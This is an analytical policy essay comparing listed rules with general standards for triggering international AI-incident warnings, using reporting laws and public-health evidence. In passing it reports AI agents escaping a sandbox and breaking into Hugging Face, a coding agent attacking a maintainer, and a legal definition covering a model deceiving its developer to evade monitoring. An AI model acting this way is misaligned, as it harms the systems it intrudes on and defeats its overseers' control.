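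The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger, automated database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Its software scans news coverage and counts possible future harms as well as actual ones. Recent entries include 850 job cuts at Qantas, Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a warning about German employment over the next 15 years. The total also changes for reasons unrelated to new events. In September, one version of the page showed about 17,629 entries, the newest from the 14th, but a version with an entry from the 16th showed about 17,048. Subtracting one total from another would therefore not give a reliable monthly rate.

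Software could sort this many reports before an official looked at them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker already uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers to find out whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people. Automatic sorting would narrow the gap between the triggers, because officials would spend their extra 2 staff-days only on the events that remained.

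### Which types are common enough for a list

Kaplow remarks that a type of act arising "even a dozen times" may justify a rule. The break-even point of 167 screened events is much higher because it covers the work on a whole list. If the list has ten items and each takes 40 staff-days to draft, a single item saves as much staff time as it took to draft after about 17 screened events of its own type, on the same assumptions about checks and reviews.

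Unauthorised access by AI agents comes close to that number on the strict count of 13 organisations and probably passes it if near misses are included. OpenAI's notices suggest a much higher figure. If each of 100 notices required the extra 2.4 staff-days from the invented example, the total would be 240 staff-days, six times the time needed to draft that one item. Many of the notices concerned minor effects that would take less time to assess, but even a quarter of that total would be more than the drafting time. This type of incident is therefore a strong candidate for a listed trigger, as Triolo suggested for the US-China channel.

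These incidents may not stay common. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of them, and OpenAI has since tightened its own controls. If developers fix the problem, the incidents could stop by the time negotiators finish writing the rule. The number of notifications also depends on which countries join the agreement. The table's cases all involve American developers, and none of the affected computers was reported to be in China, so an intrusion rule between only the United States and China might have produced no notifications. American officials would still have had to check whether the agents had reached China, but they could have done that just as quickly under either trigger.

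The other suggested triggers have much less of a record. None of the cases in the table involved an accidental attack that closed a hospital, a disruption of nuclear command systems, a stolen model or a market crash. For these events, a general standard would avoid the work of drafting detailed rules that officials might never use, provided that few other incidents resembled them. That condition may not hold for nuclear command systems. If officials had to check whether AI was behind every unexplained fault in a command network, they might make hundreds of checks without ever finding an emergency, so a clear rule for those checks could be worth writing.

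## What changes when emergencies differ from one another?

A rule saves work only on the kind of event it describes, so negotiators have to count screened events one type at a time. Kaplow illustrates this with negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Courts hear negligence cases constantly, but most kinds of negligence are rare. Perhaps one person in a decade trips over a ladder left across a hospital entrance, so if a legislature studied such accidents and wrote a rule for them, the rule would hardly ever apply. Judges therefore apply a general test of reasonable care to most accidents, while legislators write rules for conduct that recurs, such as speeding.

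### An example with 28 types

Suppose each type of event needs its own rule. As in the earlier invented examples, a rule takes 400 extra staff-days to write and saves 2.4 staff-days for each event that officials screen. Officials screen 650 events over the life of the agreement. Three common types, perhaps including break-ins by AI agents, account for 200 events each. The other 50 events belong to 25 rare types, with two events in each.

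Each rule takes 400 staff-days to write. A rule for a common type of emergency saves 480 staff-days, so writing rules for all three common types saves a net 240. A rule for a rare type saves only 4.8. Writing rules for all 28 types takes 11,200 staff-days and saves 1,560, a net loss of 9,640.

No single rule can specify which stolen models, market crashes and hospital failures deserve a warning. Negotiators who grouped the 650 events together as "AI incidents" would miss this, and would wrongly expect one rule to save 1,560 staff-days for 400 days of drafting, a net gain of 1,160. They could draft a rule to "report every AI incident", but the other government would then receive 650 messages, only six or seven of them about emergencies.

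For this purpose, two events are of the same type when the same provision can cover both. An agent in a weather archive and an agent in a bank's payment system could do very different amounts of damage, but under the intrusion rule the official has to establish the same facts about each. A stolen model needs its own item because it raises other questions, such as whether a partial copy counts. Emergencies can therefore have unrelated causes and victims and still be uniform enough for a rule.

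### What an item costs in a treaty

In the earlier list of ten solvents, one legislature settled each item in 40 staff-days. A treaty item can easily take ten times as much work, because every delegation needs its own experts. If each delegation works 40 staff-days on an item, ten delegations need 400 staff-days and two need 80. The table gives the net gain or loss, in staff-days, for the same 650 events.

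| What the drafters list | 40 staff-days per type | 80 per type | 400 per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three common types | +1,320 | +1,200 | +240 |
| All 28 types | +440 | −680 | −9,640 |

In every column, listing only the common types is better than listing all of them. The full list would leave two governments worse off, though a legislature working alone could still use it without a loss.

Disputed science also makes rules harder to write, more so for some emergencies than others. Gomez and Machado find in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that definitions are weakest for large-scale manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. Negotiators would have to agree on what those terms mean before they could set thresholds for them. Unauthorised access is easier to define because computer-crime laws have dealt with it for decades.

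Copying existing wording reduces the work of drafting a list. A rare type with two events is worth listing if the drafting takes less than 4.8 staff-days, which is plausible only when the wording already exists. American states have begun to borrow from one another. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Frontier models are the most capable ones, which SB 53 identifies by the computing power used to train them. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the New York law's author built on the Californian one. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting law. However, anyone who copies a list also copies its gaps.

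Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi, in *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2007), model a lawmaker who decides how specific to make a law. More specific laws take more effort to write and go out of date sooner, so the best level of detail falls as circumstances change faster. In the example, if new kinds of AI system made the three-item list obsolete after officials had screened 400 of the 600 common events, the list would save 960 staff-days instead of 1,440, and the net gain of 240 staff-days would become a net loss of 240.

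### The omission rate

A list used alone also leaves out some genuine emergencies, and the share it leaves out is its omission rate. If one screened event in 100 is an emergency, whatever its type, the three common types should produce six emergencies and the 25 rare types half of one. A list of only the three common types then has an omission rate of about 8 per cent. But rare events may well be more dangerous than common ones. If one in ten rare events is an emergency, the rare types produce five emergencies, and the omission rate rises to about 45 per cent.

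The staff-day totals do not include the harm from a missed warning. Adding the 25 rare types to the list makes the result worse by 9,880 staff-days, or nearly 2,000 for each of the five emergencies. A government might gladly accept that to hear about a fault in a nuclear command network. But it could get the same coverage with only 120 extra staff-days if it instead added a catch-all clause to the list and officials applied this standard well to the 50 rare events.

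Kaplow replies to people who blame rules for omissions that a law misses cases because it is too simple, not because somebody settled its content early. Diver's pilots illustrated the same point. But as Kaplow acknowledges in a footnote, legislators cannot provide for a situation that nobody foresaw, however much they spend on drafting, whereas an official applying a standard can examine the event after it happens. Broad wording helps to some extent. The intrusion rule covers methods of entry that nobody has invented yet, but not an emergency that involves no intrusion. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether lists miss events because drafters failed to imagine them or because drafters imagined them and set the threshold too high.

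### A trial on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer the most direct evidence on this. They designed a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and then worked through ten incidents to see what it would have recommended. An assessor considers eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
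2. **Scope.** Does an existing exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even before anyone confirms harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as a cluster.
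5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The third criterion is a short list, modeled on the list of diseases that governments must always report to the World Health Organization. Most of the other criteria require more judgment from the assessor. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An incident qualifies for escalation if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders.

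Gomez and colleagues chose the eight criteria from 27 candidates. They rejected intent because officials can rarely determine it early on, and the affected sector because a severe incident needs the same coordination in any sector. If they are right, AI emergencies fall into fewer types than their variety suggests, and drafters do not need separate items for accidents and attacks, or for banks and hospitals.

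For each incident, the team asked whether the procedure would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied some facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Kind of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Cyber | Escalate |
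| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Multiple agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Loss of control | Alert |
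| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Chemical and biological weapons | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Military | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Public safety | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns using AI-generated news | Manipulation | Escalate |
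| Russian-linked websites planted false stories in the data that trains chatbots | Manipulation | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although the misuse of a model by outsiders does not plainly fit any of the three conditions on the short list. The other four escalations depended on criteria further down, especially the grouping of related incidents. The short list alone would therefore have triggered only one of the five escalations. The four it would have missed were slow accumulations of harm. Governments may need to discuss these, but there is little reason to use a channel meant to prevent a war that could start within the hour.

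The results are fragile in other ways too. Two of the escalated incidents, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, scored no higher than the third severity level in any category of harm. Both reached that level in several categories, but the procedure has no way to combine categories. The paper reports that each incident passed the severity test once the assessors had grouped the individual cases, but it is hard to see how under the written criteria. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

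Gomez and colleagues caution that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might make different judgements. They suggest exercises with a wider range of participants. They also chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk and had no independent judgement of which ones deserved escalation. The three discarded cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents would be missed. Discarding the ricin plot, for example, would have been a mistake if the plot had turned out to depend on a chatbot's advice.

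### How California and the European Union define an incident

The team also used its results to criticise two existing laws. SB 53 obliges the developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

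- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

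A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

The European Union's AI Act has a shorter definition, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

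California's legislators settled more of the definition in advance. A company can establish whether someone died and can at least estimate whether damage exceeded $1 billion. Only the fourth item requires much judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as deception and how much the risk has grown. The European definition names broad areas of harm and then relies on the word "serious". It covers many more events, including a power cut that injures nobody, but companies have to decide how bad a harm must be to count as serious.

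The European Commission has been trying to reduce that burden. Its draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), concerns Article 73 of the Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Such guidance can make a standard work more like a rule, as Kaplow observed of government statements generally. The draft does not cover the large general-purpose models behind most of the 2026 agent incidents, whose developers report separately to the EU's AI Office. Article 55, as quoted in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "without undue delay", so their deadline is also a standard.

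### Four reasons the laws may miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns in these laws that could cause companies to report too little. The legal texts support most of their reading, but parts of it need correction.

Both laws generally require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but cannot see what the thief does with them, so it may never learn that the theft has become reportable. The team would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

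They describe California's condition for stolen weights as death, bodily injury or property damage, but those words come from the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. The definition for the reporting duty leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they suggest. If thieves used a stolen model to empty a thousand bank accounts, the item on stolen weights would not require a report. The 24-hour deadline would not require one either, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. They correctly point out that deception against the developer is the only item that does not require harm.

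Their reading of the European law needs a qualification. Article 73 also covers a "widespread infringement", which includes an unlawful act "likely to harm" people's collective interests, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. A company may therefore have to report before the harm occurs, at least for high-risk systems.

Judging each incident alone can understate the total harm. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate as a moderate harm, but millions of them are a severe one. SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, and its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident". The European provision on widespread infringements partly addresses this problem because it concerns collective interests. Drafters could copy a fuller solution from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act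 (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures with the same root cause.

To decide whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, a developer has to identify the relevant obligations, decide what would violate each one, and find signs of a violation in its own data. Few companies could do that during an emergency. California's two numerical thresholds are easy to apply but very high. The team's example is a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both.

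The figures apply more narrowly than the paper implies. They are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they govern the second item on the list and inform the fourth. A single injury is enough when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The example still falls outside the law because psychological harm is probably not bodily injury. DORA again takes a middle course, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, effects in two member states or losses above €100,000.

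**Some harms are continuous, with no distinct event to report.** OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These harms have no start date and constantly cross borders. Counting them as a reportable event would create a duty to report that never ends, but excluding them would mean that nobody reports them. The team proposes to borrow from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then decide how large an increase requires a report. Little data exists yet for setting a normal level, and private companies hold most of it.

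Kaplow's reply fits the first two patterns well. Legislators could have removed the harm condition or written a clause for combining incidents before anything happened, so the gaps result from the content they chose rather than from choosing it early. With fundamental rights, by contrast, a company may fail to report an event that a standard covers because it cannot work out in time what the standard requires. Continuous harms would be hard to define in either a rule or a standard until someone collects the data.

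### An omission that the drafters had foreseen

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That conclusion is easy to understand from the law's text. Nobody had reported a death or injury, and the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The item on deception comes closest to covering the attack, since the agents had escaped an environment meant to isolate them. But someone would still have had to decide whether they had deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

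The legislators had foreseen this type of attack. Their definition of catastrophic risk, written ten months earlier, explicitly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control, but they required much more harm than this attack caused. An item on unauthorised access with no harm condition would have covered it. Officials would then also have had to read reports about many trivial intrusions, including some as harmless as four minutes in a weather archive.

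Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI afterwards asked for an amendment requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal concerns monitoring, but the same words could serve as an item on a list of reportable events, and the word "could" means that reporting would not have to wait for harm. Such an item is easy to write once drafters have an incident to describe.

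SB 53 does not provide for regular updates of this kind. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Ziosi says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California's legislature can amend the definition on its own with an ordinary bill, but the United States and China would both have to agree to change a shared list, possibly just after one had failed to warn the other.

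## How well do governments apply a standard while an emergency unfolds?

In Kaplow's examples, courts decide what a standard requires after the accident, when the facts are known and the decision is no longer urgent. A duty official deciding whether to warn another government has a few hours and an incomplete account of events, and is often judging their own country's conduct. A standard leaves the hardest part of the decision until then. The best evidence on the drawbacks of postponing it comes from public health, where governments have had to report emergencies under a general test since 2007 and researchers have measured how well they apply it.

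### What a deadline adds to the cost

Kaplow cites the philosopher Joseph Raz on one advantage of rules, that people can settle them when things are calm. Negotiators who disagree about whether a rented server in Singapore counts as Chinese have time to consult engineers, think it over and change their minds, while an official who learns of an intrusion at three in the morning does not.

A rule removes only some of the pressure on the official. Even under the intrusion rule, the official has to establish what happened, and the first reports may be wrong. The serious-threat standard requires more facts, such as what the agent copied and whether it can still spread. Engineers may not have those facts for days, so the official has to wait or guess.

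Kaplow's formulas measure work in staff-days, so two staff-days count the same whether people work them over a month or in one afternoon. In an emergency, people have to be available at once. Suppose that judging a "serious threat" requires a senior official, and that one must be reachable at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so the post needs just over four people working 40 hours each. They can do other work while they wait, but if being on call takes up even a tenth of their time, it takes about 92 staff-days a year, assuming 220 working days per person. In a little over four years, that adds up to the 400 staff-days of drafting in the earlier examples.

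Applying a standard requires senior officials on duty, and the government pays for them whether it gets 50 calls a year or none. A rule also needs someone on duty, but a junior official can apply it. Rarity therefore reduces the work of applying a standard much more than the cost of being ready to apply it.

Rare emergencies also leave officials few earlier decisions to copy, and a precedent saves work only if a similar event comes along.

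### From three diseases to four questions

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind more than 190 countries. Before their 2005 revision, they required governments to report only cases of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Laboratories could usually determine whether this listed trigger applied.

In late 2002, a new kind of pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), appeared in southern China. It spread to other countries within months and killed hundreds of people. Nobody knew of the disease when drafters wrote the list, so the regulations did not require countries to report it, although they still required a report for a routine case of cholera. Better research could not have put SARS on the list. An item on clusters of severe, unexplained pneumonia might have covered it, if the drafters had thought to include one.

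The revised regulations took effect on 15 June 2007. As WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* explains, a government must now report any event on its territory that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". The cause need not be an infection, so a chemical leak can count. An annex divides the test into four questions:

- Does the event have serious consequences for people's health?
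- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS, without applying the questions. Officials must always apply the questions to certain other dangerous diseases, but they report those only if at least two answers are yes.

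Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. If they decide that an event does not require notification, they should reassess it when they learn more, according to the flow chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. They can also consult WHO in confidence about an event that does not require a report or that they do not yet understand.

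The annex therefore combines rules and standards. Its list of four triggering diseases and its requirement of two positive answers are rules, but each question is a standard. *Global Public Health Security*, a 2007 article on the new regulations, accepts that the questions require some judgement and notes that the annex includes worked examples to help officials answer them.

SARS was added to the new list only after it had caused an epidemic. The virus that causes COVID-19 was related to the SARS virus but different, so when it appeared, officials had to use the questions instead.

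### Ten invented events and 142 governments

In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten short hypothetical scenarios to 193 national focal points, the offices that countries designate to communicate with WHO at all hours (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). Of these, 142 (74 per cent) replied. For each scenario, the office answered the test's four questions and then said whether the regulations required a report.

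Seven public health experts completed the same exercise. The researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

| Events | Expert panel | Focal points |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia resembling SARS that killed health workers; arsenic in drinking water; failure of HIV drugs; a fungal toxin in wheat; a case of wild polio | Report | Between 76 and 91 per cent agreed with the panel on each event |
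| Bacteria resistant to every antibiotic; a moderate rise in dengue; blast and burn injuries from an accident; one other event | Do not report | Between 42 and 60 per cent agreed with the panel |
| An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease | No clear answer | 78 per cent would report it |

A typical office correctly classified four of the five events that the panel wanted reported, but only two of the four that it did not. The offices therefore had fairly good sensitivity (the share of reportable events they caught) but poor specificity (the share of other events they correctly judged not reportable). They were more likely to send a needless warning than to miss a necessary one.

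The polio case tests whether a listed trigger produces more agreement than a judgement. The regulations had already settled the answer, yet at least 9 per cent of the offices did not choose it. On each of the four reportable events that required judgement, at least 76 per cent reached the panel's answer. Agreement on polio was therefore at most 15 percentage points higher than on any of these events. The survey may have slightly reduced agreement on polio by making respondents work through all four questions for it too. Drafters can still expect some officials to overlook even a clear item on a list.

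The offices disagreed most where "serious", "unusual" or "significant" had no agreed meaning. For dengue, they disagreed on whether a moderate increase was serious, and Haustein and colleagues think only a numerical threshold would produce full consensus. For the resistant bacteria, most offices considered the infection serious, and the decision depended on whether it was unusual. Drug resistance has been growing for years, so one official could call the outbreak expected and another alarming. Nearly everybody agreed the accidental blast would not spread abroad, but the offices split almost evenly on whether to report it.

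The focal points also did not strictly follow the rule that two yes answers require a report. About 64 per cent broke it at least once, usually by deciding against a report after answering yes to two questions. If they had all followed it, the typical office would have correctly left unreported only one of the four events that needed no report, and would not have caught significantly more of the events that did need one. Breaking the rule therefore made their decisions more accurate, which favours discretion, at least when the people exercising it are public health professionals judging fictional outbreaks in which they have no stake.

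Agreement with the experts was also higher among offices that used the annex more often and among those in richer countries, though the two factors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation. Eighteen per cent of offices had not used the annex in the previous year, and another 51 per cent had used it less than once a month.

The survey tested judgement under easy conditions. Everyone received the same few facts, and nobody's trade was at risk. Some respondents may also have chosen to report because it seemed the responsible answer.

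### 175 real outbreaks

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used real events instead. They started from a published list of 335 occasions between 1940 and 2004 when an infectious disease emerged or became more common. They worked backwards from the most recent until they had enough events, and had 175 left after removing duplicates and events with too little information.

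One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether the event had been serious, unusual and so on. If they agreed on two of the four, the event counted as a genuine international concern.

| | Genuine international concern | No international concern | Total |
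|---|---|---|---|
| The four questions required a report | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| The four questions did not | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The test flagged 44 of the 46 genuine concerns, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. It also flagged 80 of the other 129 cases, for a specificity of 38 per cent, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms.

New pathogens caused 19 of the 46 genuine concerns, and nobody could have named them before they appeared. As a rough comparison, a list of named diseases would have missed at least 41 per cent of the concerns, while the four questions missed about 4 per cent. Broader items, such as the existing one on new influenza subtypes, would narrow the gap. This is still the strongest evidence in the health record for a standard, because it concerns the events that drafters could not foresee.

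The drawback is the 80 false alarms, which would be a heavier burden if emergencies were rarer. About one event in four in Edelstein's sample was a genuine concern, compared with one in 100 in the earlier AI examples. If a test with the same accuracy screened 1,000 events like those in the AI examples, it would catch nine or ten of the ten emergencies but also send about 614 needless warnings. That figure is probably too high, because the 175 events were all outbreaks that researchers had thought worth cataloguing, whereas most incidents on an AI duty desk would be trivial and easy to dismiss.

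In practice, governments have reported more selectively. Fearnley and Li (2013), in *International Health Regulations (2005)*, reviewed the messages that WHO's Western Pacific office received between January 2010 and June 2013. Governments had notified about 50 events, and only ten of them needed no further action. Officials evidently discard many events before applying the four questions, or overrule the answers afterwards. The count cannot show how many of those events were real emergencies.

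Edelstein and colleagues also checked each question separately, comparing the investigator's answer at the time with the experts' answer in hindsight:

| Question | Share of events on which the two answers matched |
|---|---|
| Serious? | 49.7 per cent |
| Unusual or unexpected? | 58.3 per cent |
| International spread? | 81.1 per cent |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | 96 per cent |

On seriousness, the investigator did no better than chance. Some of the mismatch comes from caution, because officials who cannot rule out a serious outcome tend to say yes. The score for restrictions may overstate how well the test works, since countries seldom impose them and anyone who always answered no would usually be right. The result for international spread is more impressive. Officials still have to predict whether an outbreak will cross a border, but people can later observe whether it did.

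This matters for the US-China channel because Bessent's phrase was "serious incident". If seriousness is the only test, officials will have to judge how serious an incident is, which is the question the investigator answered worst.

### Getting the warning out in time

Governments can judge an event correctly and still report it late. WHO's Western Pacific office runs an annual drill called Exercise Crystal, in which focal points respond to an invented event. Fearnley and Li report that 21 of the region's 27 focal points took part in December 2012. More than 86 per cent of them, or about 18, used the annex to conclude correctly that the event required a notification, but only 15 completed the notification within the five hours allowed. So about three reached the right answer but missed the deadline. Some of the six that didn't take part were dealing with real health emergencies, and an event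 that requires notification could also coincide with another emergency.

Much of the delay in real cases comes from officials above the focal point. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, interviewed 29 focal points and then surveyed 133. Nearly nine in ten thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. A minister's office is more likely to want a say when the text is open to interpretation than when the event is a confirmed case of wild polio.

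Still, about 95 per cent of focal points said the annex was always or usually useful for deciding whether to report an event. Half also wanted disease-specific thresholds and two-thirds wanted more practice cases, which would settle more of the standard's content in advance. The annex is also easy to misread. Even Anema and colleagues, who evaluated it for WHO, describe cholera, plague and yellow fever as diseases that governments must always report, which has not been true since 2007.

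*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions* later asked offices what they had done in practice. Thirteen per cent had never sent a notification. Of those that had, 76 per cent based the decision mostly or completely on the annex. Only 5 per cent admitted ever having decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency. Some had judged the outbreak to be local, one had applied the test too late, and one mentioned "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have little reason to admit this in a survey, so the true figure could well be higher.

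Haustein and colleagues offer one reason to look beyond the standard's wording. A WHO audit had found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information about outbreaks, even though the survey showed they could recognise one on paper. The researchers suspected weak disease surveillance, poor communication within countries, and politics, none of which a better test would have fixed.

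### Few cases to copy

Governments decide only whether an event *may* be an international emergency. WHO's director-general then decides whether it is one, on the advice of a committee of outside experts. The director-general is also applying a standard, and for years had almost no precedents to follow. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, WHO had by 2012 applied the full emergency provisions to just one event, the influenza pandemic of 2009 and 2010. The first committee met quickly, by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, but its members had no earlier decision to consult.

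The next three cases did not resemble the first. In 2012 and 2013, some people expected WHO to declare an emergency over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a new coronavirus disease, but it did not qualify. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* recounts that WHO declared emergencies for polio and Ebola that year. Polio was an old disease that was spreading across borders again, while Ebola was overwhelming hospitals in West Africa. Critics can call these decisions inconsistent, while defenders can answer that the diseases differed in every way that mattered. Four cases are too few to settle the argument, and a future committee could cite almost any of them to support its view.

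The Ebola epidemic prompted proposals for a clearer test for declaring an emergency. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that WHO gave too little weight to whether a country needed outside help and too much to factors such as the current number of cases. A poor country can lose control of an outbreak while the number of cases is still low. The article proposes making the need for help a main condition for declaring an emergency and having WHO re-examine its criteria after every major emergency. Drafters would then revise the text based on what they learned from each event, without waiting for similar events to build up precedents.

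COVID-19 tested both decisions. Jee (2020) wrote *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* as one of the committee's 15 members. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency only after the second meeting. The standard let the committee change its advice as the outbreak grew, as standards are meant to, but it also delayed the declaration by a week. Jee says one purpose of a declaration was to get countries with weak health systems to prepare quickly, and those countries had the most to lose from waiting.

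WHO's office in Beijing learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia from a public notice that Wuhan's health commission posted on 31 December 2019. Critics say Chinese officials already knew enough to report it sooner. Wilson, Halabi and colleagues (2021), in *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, note that the COVID-19 pandemic brought countries' compliance under scrutiny. The wording of the regulations was probably not the obstacle, because a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause could plausibly have satisfied the questions about seriousness and unusualness by itself. But a standard makes it harder for outsiders to tell deliberate silence from honest doubt, because an official who reports late can always claim to have been weighing the evidence.

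Governments amended the regulations in 2024, partly in response to the pandemic. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the new text, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely among countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of each. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. The amendments also require each country to designate a national authority to coordinate the regulations at home.

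The new definition is a more complex standard than the old one. The words "at high risk" allow WHO to act before the harm occurs, which most of California's definition of an AI incident does not allow. But the new definition applies only to events that already count as international emergencies, so it doesn't help an official in a provincial capital who is looking at the first dozen cases.

Those officials could learn from each other's past decisions if anyone recorded them. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, examined ten years of Australia's records, covering 951 events, but could not tell which events Australia had passed on to WHO, or why. Australia has a well-organised health system, yet its hundreds of decisions created almost no usable precedent. Talwar and Kirk recommend that focal points write down their reasons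 and compare them with those of other countries. Officials who report AI emergencies could easily do the same, but they would need to start with the first decision.

### What carries over to AI

The health evidence supports a standard most clearly for new kinds of events. The four questions identified almost all the outbreaks that later mattered, including ones that no list could have named. An AI trigger would also have to cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. Health officials erred mostly towards reporting too much, and there is some reason to expect the same of AI officials if a needless warning has few consequences for them.

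In health, a false alarm does little harm. WHO keeps notifications confidential and treats them as the start of a conversation, so a false alarm may be resolved by e-mail. An American official using the new channel would be writing directly to Beijing. Anema and colleagues found that 16 per cent of focal points worried that early contact with WHO would needlessly alarm a neighbouring government, while 31 per cent had the same worry about contacting the neighbour's own focal point. Rivals with nuclear weapons have more reason to hesitate than ordinary neighbours, so although the health studies found too many warnings, the new channel could easily carry too few.

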